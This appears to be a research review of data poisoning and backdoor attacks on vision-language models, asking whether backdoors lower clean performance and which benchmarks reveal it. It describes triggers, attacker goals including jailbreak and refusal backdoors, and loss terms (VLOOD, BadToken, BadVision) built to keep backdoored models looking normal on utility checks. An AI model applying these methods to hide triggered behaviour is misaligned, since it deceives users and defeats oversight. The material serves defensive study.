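# Detecting Utility Loss in Poisoned and Backdoored Vision-Language Models

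## Instruction-tuned vision-language models, poisoning and backdoors

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text, for example by captioning a photograph or answering a question about a chart. Papers also use the terms large vision-language model (LVLM) and multimodal large language model (MLLM) for much the same thing. Most VLMs learn to follow instructions about images through visual instruction tuning, which trains them on triples of an image, an instruction and the desired response. Developers need very many triples, so they scrape them, generate them with other models or accept them from users. Anyone who can slip altered triples into the training data gains some influence over the finished model's behaviour, and doing so is called data poisoning. The best-known result is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when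 a particular trigger appears in the input, so ordinary testing can miss it.

### From image and question to answer

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, listed 13 VLMs commonly used in attack research and divided each into the same three parts. The vision encoder is a network, usually trained on images beforehand, that turns a picture into lists of numbers called features. The connector, also called a projector, an adapter or a merger, is a small trained module that turns those features into inputs for the language model. The language model is the same kind of network that powers a text-only chatbot. Newer systems keep this design. For example, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules in a family of models with up to 235 billion parameters.

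The vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in many backdoor experiments, works on images of 336 by 336 pixels. It divides each image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and computes a feature vector for each patch. The connector then maps each feature vector to a token, a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for pieces of words. In the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single matrix $W$, so the image tokens were $H = WZ$ for image features $Z$. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. Both connectors produce one token per patch, so LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens per image, as *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) notes. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of features into one token.

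The language model receives one sequence, typically some fixed system text, then the image tokens, then the question. It handles the image tokens like any others; *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors of Qwen2.5-VL as "simply put in the context of the language model". The model computes a probability for every possible next token, outputs one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it has produced an answer such as "The car is red."

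### Attention over image tokens

Information from the photograph reaches the answer through attention. In each layer of the language model, every token gathers information from the tokens before it, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the model computes from the two tokens and $d$ is their length. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so they work as shares. Just before the model emits "red", it might place 30% of its attention on the 576 image tokens, 50% on the text of the prompt and 20% on the words of the answer so far.

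Each layer of a model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and researchers summarise these weights in different ways. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages over all heads and layers and reports one share each for image, prompt and earlier answer tokens. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) examines each head separately, using the weights from the last token of the question. Averaging is simpler but can hide an anomaly in a single head. The total attention on the image is also a different measure from how widely that attention spreads over the patches, since a model can give the image a normal share and still concentrate nearly all of it on one corner.

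### What fine-tuning optimises

Instruction tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the responses in the training data become more probable. For $N$ triples of image $I_i$, instruction $x_i$ and response $y_i$, the training procedure minimises the average negative log-likelihood

$$L(\Psi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\Psi(y_i \mid I_i, x_i),$$

where $\Psi$ stands for the model's weights. Since the model writes one token at a time, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the image, the instruction and the response so far. Some papers, such as *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), also divide by the number of tokens in the response. Only response tokens count towards the loss. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one at 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training pushes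 hardest where the model found the given response surprising.

This formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If a hundred triples pair a certain pattern in the image with a refusal, the model can lower its loss by learning that association. The clean triples, which are usually far more numerous, still train the model to give correct answers, so the same objective also favours good behaviour from a backdoored model whenever the trigger is absent.

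Developers rarely update all the weights at every stage. Liu, Li and colleagues kept LLaVA's vision encoder frozen throughout. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and language model together on 158,000 instruction triples. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) still presents this two-stage method as typical, while the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a general recipe in which instruction tuning updates all three parts.

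People who adapt an existing model to a narrower task often train far fewer parameters. Some tune only the connector. Others use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This method freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, for a large weight matrix $W$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. *Read Before You Use* (2026) applies LoRA at this rank to the language model of Qwen3-VL and leaves the encoder and connector unchanged.

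The choice of which parts to train determines which weights poisoning can alter, and so which weights a later inspection or repair must cover, but it offers little protection by itself. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on two open VLMs, reports that backdoors work after training the vision encoder alone, the language model alone, or LoRA matrices.

### Poisoning with and without a trigger

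Poisoned data can make a model wrong about a subject every time that subject comes up. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) reserves the term data poisoning for this case, in which the bad behaviour appears on benign inputs. Its example is Shadowcast, an attack whose poisoned image-text pairs look unremarkable to a human reviewer but teach the model to misidentify something or describe it in a slanted way. A user who later submits an ordinary, unaltered photograph of the affected subject gets the wrong answer.

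A backdoor, by contrast, stays dormant until its trigger appears. The trigger may be a patch or faint pattern in the image, a word or phrase in the instruction, or a combination of image and text. Jain and colleagues also describe backdoors that fire when the conversation turns to a certain object. These are harder to distinguish from triggerless poisoning, because the object can come up in ordinary use just as a poisoned subject can. *BackdoorVLM*, for example, classes Shadowcast as a semantic backdoor. For someone testing a model, the label matters less than whether the test set contains whatever sets off the behaviour. A set with plenty of pictures of the affected subject may expose triggerless poisoning, but it will almost never contain an arbitrary patch that the attacker invented.

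### What the attacker controls

The weaker kind of attacker only supplies data. *CBV* (2026), a paper on backdoors whose training examples look natural, assumes an adversary who publishes a poisoned dataset on a public repository and knows nothing about the model that will be trained on it. *ProjLens* (2026) points to VLM providers, who need so much instruction data that they cannot vouch for all of it. Attackers can also introduce poisoned examples through scraped web data and user submissions. In this setting, the victim holds the dataset and runs the training, so they can screen the examples or train more cautiously.

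An attacker who controls training is stronger than one who only supplies data. *BackdoorVLM* expresses the difference using the loss $L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda L_{\text{backdoor}}$. An attacker who only supplies data has to accept the ordinary loss for both terms, with $\lambda = 1$. One who controls training can choose $\lambda$ and add terms that keep the model's clean behaviour close to the original. This attacker can optimise directly for passing a check of ordinary performance, so such a check provides weaker evidence than it would if the attacker had only supplied data.

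A fine-tuning service could insert a backdoor, since the customer hands over a job and receives weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, assume an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process but alters only the connector or the LoRA matrices. They argue that changes elsewhere would be too easy to catch because the customer could compare the supposedly frozen weights with the official release. Someone who downloads a complete checkpoint from an unknown source may have no official release to compare it with, so the vision encoder, connector or language model could be compromised. Jain and colleagues describe an attack on the vision encoder alone, which carries the backdoor into every VLM that later reuses the encoder.

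### The basic measures

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. If a company fine-tunes a VLM on 10,000 triples and 100 of them are poisoned, the poisoning rate is 1%.

Investigators who know the trigger add it to 500 test inputs, and the model produces the attacker's chosen behaviour on 460, an attack success rate (ASR) of 92%. They then run 2,000 inputs without the trigger and see the same behaviour 4 times, a false activation rate of 0.2%. An attacker wants the false activation rate near zero, because a backdoor that activates without its trigger is soon noticed.

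Clean utility is the model's measured performance on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Utility loss is the drop in clean utility from a stated comparison model, and the choice of comparison can determine whether the result is a loss or a gain. Suppose the suspect model answers 742 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly, for a clean utility of 74.2%. The base model, before this fine-tuning, answered 731 correctly, and a matched clean model, trained with the same settings and data but without the poison, answered 755. The suspect model has gained 1.1 percentage points over the base model but lost 1.3 points against the matched clean model. Only the comparison with the matched clean model isolates the effect of the poison, because the gain over the base model also includes the effect of the legitimate training data.

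Published poisoning rates need careful reading because the denominator can be either the number of clean examples or the total. *BackdoorVLM* adds 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones and reports a rate of roughly 1%, dividing by the clean examples. The two conventions nearly agree at such low rates but differ widely at high ones. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,000 examples, of which 1,500 were poisoned, so the rate is 50% of the total but 100% of the number of clean examples. That proportion is also far higher than a data supplier could expect to slip into a large collection.

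### What attackers make the model do

An attack success rate (ASR) means little without a definition of success, which depends on the attacker's goal. *BackdoorVLM* sorts these goals into five categories and sets a separate success criterion for each.

| Goal | Behaviour when the trigger is present | What *BackdoorVLM* counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | The model declines the request, whatever it is | The output matches a fixed refusal exactly |
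| Malicious injection | The model answers normally, then appends the attacker's text | The output ends with the planted phrase |
| Jailbreak | The model complies with harmful requests that it should refuse | The output opens with a set phrase of compliance |
| Concept substitution | The model names one thing as another in otherwise fluent text | "Banana" appears where "car" belongs |
| Perceptual hijack | The model responds as if it had received a different image, chosen by the attacker | The output mentions the Mona Lisa |

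The attack goals differ in how visible they are. A user would notice a refusal to describe a harmless holiday photograph. Malicious injection leaves the main answer intact, so an accuracy score could stay high even on triggered inputs. Concept substitution may be the hardest to spot, because the sentence around the wrong word still reads well.

The criteria are easy to automate but can misclassify responses. A response that opens with a phrase of compliance counts as a jailbreak even if it contains nothing harmful. False activation rates also need to be compared with an unpoisoned model's rate for the same goal, because LLaVA-1.5 met the jailbreak criterion on 35.6% of harmful requests before any poisoning and without any trigger. A high rate on a suspect model could therefore reflect weak safety training rather than an attack.

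Measuring whether a fine-tuned model has become worse at ordinary work does not establish whether it contains a hidden behaviour. Clean but narrow training data can lower a model's scores with no attacker involved, and a backdoor need not lower them. *BackdoorVLM* reports results for LLaVA-1.5 models trained for targeted refusal, including one whose trigger worked every time and one whose trigger never worked. They scored 75.2 and 75.3, respectively, on a standard question-answering test.

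## What poisoned fine-tuning does to performance on clean inputs

A working backdoor usually seems to reduce a VLM's performance on clean inputs very little. In *BackdoorVLM*, models with working refusal backdoors scored nearly the same on question answering as models whose refusal backdoors failed. Larger losses often come from how the attacker trained the model, and some of the worst-damaged models in the literature contain no working backdoor.

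### Why one model can satisfy both goals

Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data minimises a sum over $N$ clean and $M$ poisoned examples:

$$L(\Psi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\Psi(y_i \mid I_i, x_i) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_\Psi(y^*_j \mid \tilde I_j, \tilde x_j),$$

where $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde x_j$ are an image and instruction that carry the trigger and $y^*_j$ is the attacker's response. The two parts conflict only if the model has to respond differently to inputs that it cannot tell apart. A rare word in the instruction removes the conflict. The model can learn to refuse when the word is present and to answer otherwise, and this rule makes both parts small.

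If the model can't detect the trigger, a poisoned example is equivalent to an ordinary question with a refusal as its answer. The model then minimizes its loss by giving refusals a probability equal to their share of the training data. With 200 poisoned examples among 20,200, that probability is about 1%. A model that always outputs its most probable response will never refuse, so the attack fails and does no visible harm. But if half the examples are poisoned, the probability rises to 50%, and the model can start refusing clean inputs too.

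The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much the model gains by learning to detect the trigger. If $\rho$ is the poisoned share, a model that misses the trigger pays an extra average loss per response of

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

This is about 0.06 for 200 poisoned examples out of 20,200 and about 0.19 for 1,000 out of 21,000. The calculation simplifies by treating each response as one choice between refusing and answering, but it helps explain why an inconspicuous trigger might fail at a poisoning rate of 1% and succeed at 5%.

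Even a distinctive trigger can somewhat reduce performance on clean inputs, because the model uses many of the same weights for clean and triggered inputs. Clean examples in the training set correct most of this interference as it arises, but they correct less of it if there are few of them or if they differ from the inputs the model will later handle.

### Attack success at 1% and 5% poisoning

*BackdoorVLM* tested 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Three attacks used text triggers, five used image triggers and four combined the two. The clean training data consisted of captions, question-answer pairs and dialogues about images. The main experiments trained the language model and connector but kept the vision encoder frozen.

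Two scores measured performance on clean inputs. CIDEr rates a caption by how many word sequences it shares with human-written captions of the same image, with more weight on distinctive phrases. It can exceed 100. The VQA score is the percentage accuracy of answers to short questions about images, with answers earning credit for agreeing with human annotators.

The attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5 show how much depends on the trigger:

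| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 1% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 98.4 |
| Small image patch | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 1% | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 93.8 |
| VL-Trojan (text plus patch) | 1% | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 68.3 | 98.6 |
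| Small image patch | 5% | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 |

Text triggers worked almost perfectly for every goal except concept substitution. The small patch mostly failed at 1%, while a faint picture blended over the whole image succeeded. Qwen2.5-VL was about as vulnerable to text triggers but less vulnerable to the blended picture, which succeeded between 29.9% and 72.2% of the time.

Clean scores barely varied across these attacks. At 1% poisoning, every LLaVA model scored between 75.1 and 75.3 on VQAv2, a standard visual question-answering benchmark, whether or not its backdoor worked. The base model scored 76.7. Models with failed triggers dropped as much as the others, so the fine-tuning itself is a likelier cause than the backdoor. Captioning scores rose from 106.1 to about 126, probably because the models were trained on captions in the style of the test set. A model with a failed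 trigger is an imperfect substitute for a matched clean model, since its training data still contained the poison, but these results suggest that a working backdoor lowers clean scores by a few tenths of a point at most in this setting.

VL-Trojan and MABA, two attacks that combine text and image triggers, relied mostly on the text. For targeted refusal on LLaVA, the text part alone worked 100% of the time and the image part alone never did. An attacker can make the backdoor less likely to activate on one part alone by adding training examples that pair a single part with a normal response. With such examples, VL-Trojan's text part alone caused refusals in 9.3% of cases, while both parts together still succeeded 98.8% of the time. Tests for false activation should therefore include each part of a suspected trigger separately, because a backdoor that never activates on completely clean inputs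 may still activate on part of its trigger.

### When the behaviour reaches clean inputs

The patch that failed at 1% did harm LLaVA's answers to clean questions about cars. For concept substitution, the poisoned examples trained the model to call a car a banana when the trigger was present. The model made this substitution in 17.1% of test cases with the trigger, but also in 11.2% of cases without it, while its VQA score stayed at 75.2.

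The overall poisoning rate understates the risk here. These poisoned examples all concerned cars, so they probably made up far more than 1% of the training examples about cars. If the model can't reliably detect the trigger, its behaviour on cars depends on that share. Targeted refusal avoided this problem because its poisoned examples covered many subjects and clean examples outnumbered them in each one. A failed attack can therefore harm ordinary users more than a successful one. The rare-word trigger succeeded, producing the same substitution in 73.0% of triggered cases and in none of the clean ones.

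For jailbreaks, the poisoned model would have looked safer than the base model on a standard safety test. With the rare-word attack, the share of harmful requests without the trigger that met the jailbreak criterion fell from 35.6% in the base model to 0.0%. The share fell because *BackdoorVLM* added training examples in which the model refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger, to make the backdoor more precise.

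Evidence on utility at 5% poisoning is less consistent. *BackdoorVLM* gives two sets of results for the small patch on LLaVA at this rate. For targeted refusal, one set has a CIDEr score of 125.2 and a VQA score of 75.2, and the other has 121.5 and 74.2. Attack success is nearly identical, at 99.3% and 99.0%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but a similar one appears for all five goals, which suggests a difference in training settings rather than chance.

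This matters for interpreting the other 5% results. The blended picture, for example, left the refusal model at 130.0 and 76.0, well above either patch result. *BackdoorVLM* takes the spread between triggers as a sign that poisoning has unstable effects on clean performance. That interpretation is uncertain, because unexplained differences between runs of the same attack are half as large as some of the differences between attacks.

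In runs of up to five passes through the data, *BackdoorVLM* found that longer training made the patch trigger more reliable, even at 1% poisoning, but that too much training degraded utility. It attributes this loss to overfitting on the poisoned examples. Repeated passes over the same clean examples could have a similar effect, and telling the two causes apart would require a clean model trained for equally long.

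### Which parts the attacker trains

A comparison of training methods gives the clearest evidence that utility loss and attack success do not always go together. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 with the small patch, 5% poisoning and targeted refusal as the goal. The last row uses the special losses of the BadToken attack (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which the next part of this section explains.

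| What the attacker trained | CIDEr | VQA score | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 121.4 | 75.8 | 99.8 |
| Language model only | 124.9 | 75.1 | 99.6 |
| Language model and connector | 125.2 | 75.2 | 99.3 |
| All parts | 126.2 | 75.2 | 99.9 |
| Language model and connector, with LoRA | 122.3 | 74.0 | 99.5 |
| All parts, with LoRA | 119.4 | 72.4 | 100.0 |
| All parts, with LoRA and BadToken's losses | 112.0 | 65.6 | 99.9 |

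The attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time in every row, but the VQA scores span more than ten points. All seven models have a backdoor, so the presence of one can't explain that range.

LoRA did worse than full training here, even though it changes the model in a more restricted way. This result is probably weak evidence about LoRA in general. *BackdoorVLM* notes that each method would need its own training settings to balance utility and attack success, and a learning rate that suits one method can be wrong for another. A clean LoRA run with the same settings might have lost just as much utility.

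Which part of the model the attacker trains also affects what the attack can achieve. Training only the vision encoder was enough to cause refusals, but concept substitution then succeeded in 41.4% of cases, compared with 64.8% when the attacker trained the language model and connector. Perceptual hijack worked better with the vision encoder, succeeding in 85.6% of cases compared with 59.5% for the language model and connector. This makes sense because replacing one perceived image with another mainly changes visual features, while swapping a single word in an otherwise accurate sentence requires finer control over the text.

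### Losses meant to protect clean utility

Attackers who control training can add protective terms to the loss, as TrojVLM, VLOOD and BadToken do. All three attacks are claimed to preserve utility. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents both TrojVLM and VLOOD. TrojVLM inserts the attacker's text into an answer while trying to keep the rest of the answer faithful to the image. This protects the quality of triggered outputs rather than performance on clean inputs.

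VLOOD addresses both. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, assume that the attacker has a finished model but not the data behind it. The attacker therefore trains on 3,000 clean examples from some other public dataset and 3,000 poisoned copies. This is a setting in which plain poisoning should be costly, because half the data is poisoned and the clean half doesn't match the model's original task. The full loss is

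$$L = (1-\lambda)(L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{CKP}}) + \lambda(L_{\text{poison}} + L_{\text{CCP}}).$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{poison}}$ are the ordinary losses on clean and poisoned examples. $L_{\text{CKP}}$, for clean knowledge preservation, penalises differences between the model's output probabilities on clean inputs and those of a frozen copy of the original. $L_{\text{CCP}}$, for conceptual consistency preservation, keeps the triggered output close to the intended sentence, so that it still describes the image apart from the planted text. The weight $\lambda$ changes during training to balance the clean and poisoned examples.

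Lyu and colleagues tested each component of their method on BLIP-2, an older VLM, using the Flickr8k captioning dataset. With the ordinary loss alone, 62.7% of captions for clean images contained the attacker's phrase. Adding only the clean-preservation term reduced this rate to zero but also erased the backdoor. Adding only the consistency term raised the rate to 85.2%. With the full method, the phrase never appeared in captions for clean images, the attack success rate was 99.9%, and the clean CIDEr score was 115.0, compared with 113.5 for the original model.

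The model with 62.7% false activation still had a CIDEr score of 111.9, so someone who looked only at CIDEr would have missed an obvious fault. It's hard to see how captions could score so well when most of them contained five irrelevant words, and Lyu and colleagues say they removed the planted text before scoring only for triggered inputs.

VLOOD preserves clean performance less well on question answering than on captioning. The VQA score fell from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2 and from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. Lyu and colleagues describe this as good performance on clean inputs. VLOOD scored higher than all the competing attacks on VQAv2, but Blended and Shadowcast scored slightly higher on OK-VQA. Some of the loss may also come from training on a different dataset. Fine-tuning a model on the 3,000 clean examples alone would have tested this.

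BadToken changes or adds particular words in the output, for example by replacing "dog" with "cat". Its designers found that the attack needed a trainable vision encoder: success on that substitution was 98% with one and 26% with the encoder frozen. But changing the encoder risks giving the language model features that it no longer interprets correctly. Yuan and colleagues therefore added an embedding loss, which rewards the encoder and connector for producing nearly the same features on clean images as frozen copies of the originals. The total is

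$$L = \alpha L_{\text{bd}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{cl}} + \beta L_{\text{emb}},$$

where $L_{\text{bd}}$ trains the backdoor and $L_{\text{cl}}$ trains correct responses to clean images.

In their own tests, removing either protective term hurt performance on clean inputs. Without the clean loss ($\alpha$ set to 1), the model replaced "dog" with "cat" on 90% of clean test images. Without the embedding loss, the clean captions' BLEU score, another measure of overlap with reference texts, was 1.37, compared with 5.63 with the loss and 5.97 for the original model. The embedding loss made much less difference for the attack that adds text.

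The evidence that BadToken preserves utility is weak, though. Yuan and colleagues used 100 examples per task and compared the outputs with reference answers from GPT-4o, so the scores measure similarity to GPT-4o's wording more than accuracy. With a stronger embedding loss, the backdoored model reached a BLEU score of 7.42, compared with 5.97 for the original model, but it seems unlikely that the attack improved its captioning.

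In *BackdoorVLM*'s re-test, a model trained with BadToken's losses scored 65.6 on VQA, compared with 72.4 for a LoRA attack on the same parts of the model without them. The losses also failed at concept substitution, BadToken's speciality. The model said "banana" for "car" in 25.7% of triggered cases and 20.3% of clean ones. The re-test kept the original loss weights but otherwise used the benchmark's data and training settings, so better tuning might have helped. Even so, the results show that a loss term designed to preserve utility doesn't guarantee that it will do so outside the original experiment. *BackdoorVLM* didn't test TrojVLM or VLOOD.

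### Backdoors inherited from a component

VLM developers often use a published vision encoder without changing its weights, so they inherit any backdoor in it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack that exploits this practice. It trains the encoder to produce nearly the same features for an image with a faint trigger as for a target image the attacker chose. The language model then describes the target image and can answer follow-up questions about it, even though nobody has tampered with the language model.

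To protect clean performance, BadVision trains the encoder to give clean images the same features as before. It also adjusts the trigger to the original encoder first, so the encoder needs to change less. For LLaVA's encoder, the average cosine similarity between old and new features on clean images was about 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

Liu and Zhang report the following scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on clean inputs. Their main attack, the targeted version, makes the model respond as if it had been shown an image the attacker chose. The untargeted version only makes its answers wrong. BadEncoder is an older attack designed for image classifiers, which Liu and Zhang adapted for comparison.

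| Encoder | VQAv2 | GQA | COCO CIDEr | Flickr30k CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5 | 62.3 | 91.2 | 71.8 |
| BadVision, targeted | 78.4 | 61.7 | 86.6 | 67.1 |
| BadVision, untargeted | 77.6 | 62.4 | 95.6 | 74.5 |
| BadEncoder | 37.7 | 38.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Liu and Zhang report that the targeted attack lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points over eight benchmarks. All three captioning scores fell by between 3.9 and 4.7 points, while the five question-answering and object-recognition scores fell by 0.6 or less. Captions may be more sensitive because they draw on many details of an image, whereas a short answer often needs only one. The untargeted version of the attack doesn't have the same effect on captioning, so poisoning an encoder doesn't necessarily cause this loss.

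BadEncoder severely degraded LLaVA's performance on clean inputs, yet the attack succeeded only 0% to 4% of the time. Clean features had a similarity of only about 0.55 to the originals, so the language model was receiving inputs unlike those it had learned to interpret. On MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, the same attack succeeded about 99% of the time, and clean scores were close to those under BadVision. An attack's effect on utility in one model therefore does not reliably predict its effect in another.

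*BackdoorVLM* re-tested BadVision and largely confirmed that it preserves utility. CIDEr fell from 106.1 to 105.4 and the VQA score from 76.7 to 76.5. The base model is the right comparison because the attack replaces the encoder and involves no legitimate fine-tuning. However, the attack succeeded only 52.7% of the time, compared with nearly 100% in the original paper. The re-test used a different target image and asked varied questions rather than just requesting captions, and either change could explain some of the gap.

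A backdoor in the language model can also spread to image inputs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, used LoRA to implant backdoors with text triggers in 13 open VLMs from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. They trained on text alone and left the vision encoders unchanged, then looked for altered images that would activate the same behaviour with no trigger in the text. This can work because image and text tokens enter the language model as vectors in one sequence. If an image produces tokens similar enough to the trigger's, the model may react as if the trigger were in the text.

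Wang and colleagues argue that the image step can't reduce clean utility any further because it doesn't change any weights. This holds only relative to a model that already has the text backdoor, so it doesn't account for any utility lost to the backdoor itself. The experiments start from complete VLMs, so they don't directly test what happens when a developer builds a VLM around an already poisoned language model. They do suggest that an unmodified encoder and clean image data are not enough to rule out an image that activates a backdoor. The attacker needs a lot of access for this, including the model's weights and the original text trigger.

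### Model size

These measurements come from small open models, mostly with around 7 billion parameters, so extrapolating to the largest current VLMs would be risky. Liu and Zhang also transferred their poisoned encoder to LLaVA-1.5-13B, where the attack worked every time without further training, but they report attack success and false activation for that model rather than clean benchmark scores.

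One result hints that a model's capacity affects how much clean performance it loses when backdoored. Liu and Zhang suggest that BadEncoder severely damaged LLaVA's encoder but not MiniGPT-4's because MiniGPT-4's is larger and had more room to learn the backdoor alongside its normal function. If they are right, bigger models might lose even less clean performance when backdoored. But the two encoders were also trained differently, and a comparison of two models can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

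## Choosing benchmarks that show whether clean performance is preserved

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs, and either part can hide damage to a model. The inputs might not test the skill the model has lost, or the score might depend more on how an answer is worded than on whether it is correct.

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, fine-tuned Otter, a small open VLM, at a poisoning rate of 1% and tested its captions on two photo datasets, Flickr30k and COCO. One attack, SSBA, hides its trigger in faint changes across the image. On Flickr30k, the model poisoned with SSBA had a BLEU-4 score of 10.7, compared with 16.2 for a model trained on clean data. On COCO, it scored 18.2 and the clean model scored 17.8, so testing only on COCO would have shown no harm. None of the six other attacks caused a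 similar drop on Flickr30k, so this one could be a quirk of a single experiment. Still, all eight caption scores fell on Flickr30k, so a fault in one metric is unlikely to explain the drop.

### What backdoor papers measure

COCO and VQAv2 are the most common choices. COCO contains everyday photographs, each with five captions by different people. VQAv2 contains questions about COCO photographs, and most of the answers are a word or two long. *BackdoorVLM* uses both datasets, and Yuan and colleagues test BadToken on both. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 6,000 COCO images for training and 768 others for testing.

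*BackdoorVLM* measured utility on held-out examples from COCO and VQAv2, which also supplied clean training data. Its scores therefore cover tasks the model had just been trained on. They would probably not show a decline in reading charts or solving geometry problems, because COCO and VQAv2 rarely require those skills.

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang et al., 2025) uses narrower tasks because it studies customers who tune a model for one job. ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions about school science, such as which country a map highlights. IconQA has multiple-choice questions about simple diagrams, and RSVQA has short questions about satellite images. The fourth task is captioning Flickr30k photographs, which mostly show people and animals. Rong and colleagues tuned a model on each task and tested it on the same task. A model tuned on satellite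 images could therefore get much worse at describing ordinary photographs without any change in its RSVQA score.

Some papers test more than captioning and everyday questions. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) compares a clean and a poisoned model on GQA and MME. The questions in GQA come from detailed annotations of objects and their relations, so many take several steps to answer, such as finding the cup to the left of a laptop and naming its colour. MME is a broad suite of yes-or-no questions. Work on triggerless poisoning has used GQA together with VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by blind people and their questions about them. Many of these images are blurred or badly framed, so VizWiz could reveal a loss of robustness that would not show up on clear, well-framed photographs.

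In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the connector in models that accept images, audio and text. They measured clean performance by comparing the models' outputs with reference captions.

| Paper | Benchmarks for clean performance | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorVLM* | COCO, VQAv2 | CIDEr, VQA score |
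| Yuan and colleagues | COCO, VQAv2 (100 samples from each) | BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L against GPT-4o's answers |
| Lyu and colleagues | Flickr8k, VQAv2, OK-VQA | CIDEr, VQA score |
| Liu and Zhang | Eight, including VQAv2, GQA, COCO and Flickr30k | CIDEr for captions, accuracy for questions |
| Xun and colleagues | COCO, Flickr30k | Eight caption scores |
| Rong and colleagues | ScienceQA, IconQA, RSVQA, Flickr30k | Accuracy for questions, CIDEr for captions |
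| Wang and colleagues | COCO images and text, Clotho audio | BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, METEOR |
| *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* | GQA, MME | Accuracy |

Few papers in this literature seem to test models on broad benchmark suites. Most of the evidence that backdoors preserve utility comes from captioning and short-answer questions about everyday photographs.

### Calculating the VQA score

Ten people answered each VQAv2 question, and they often disagreed. The VQA score gives a model full credit for a common answer and partial credit for a rare one. For each question, the scoring program leaves out one person at a time and counts how many of the other nine gave the model's answer. Three matches or more earn full credit. The score for the question is the average over the ten rounds:

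$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\min\!\left(\frac{k_i}{3},\,1\right),$$

where $k_i$ is the number of matches after leaving out person $i$.

Suppose eight people said that a car was red and two said maroon, and the model answers "maroon". In the two rounds that leave out someone who said maroon, only one match remains, for a credit of 1/3. In the other eight rounds there are two matches, for a credit of 2/3. The score is

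$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 8 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{10} = 0.6.$$

If the model had answered "red", it would have scored 1. Suppose the test has two more questions. The model's answer to the first matches the answers of eight people, and its answer to the second matches nobody's. Its VQA score over the three questions is $(0.6 + 1 + 0)/3$, or 53.3%. Some programs skip the rounds and divide the number of matches by three, which would give "maroon" 0.67, so the same program needs to score both models in a comparison.

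The VQA scoring program matches the text of answers. It ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, but "the car is red" still doesn't match "red". Evaluators therefore usually tell the model to answer with a single word or phrase. If fine-tuning makes a model wordier, its score can fall sharply even though its answers are still correct. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong will quickly show whether this has happened.

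### How caption scores work

People describe the same photograph in different words, so caption scores measure overlap with several reference captions. Most of these scores count n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words.

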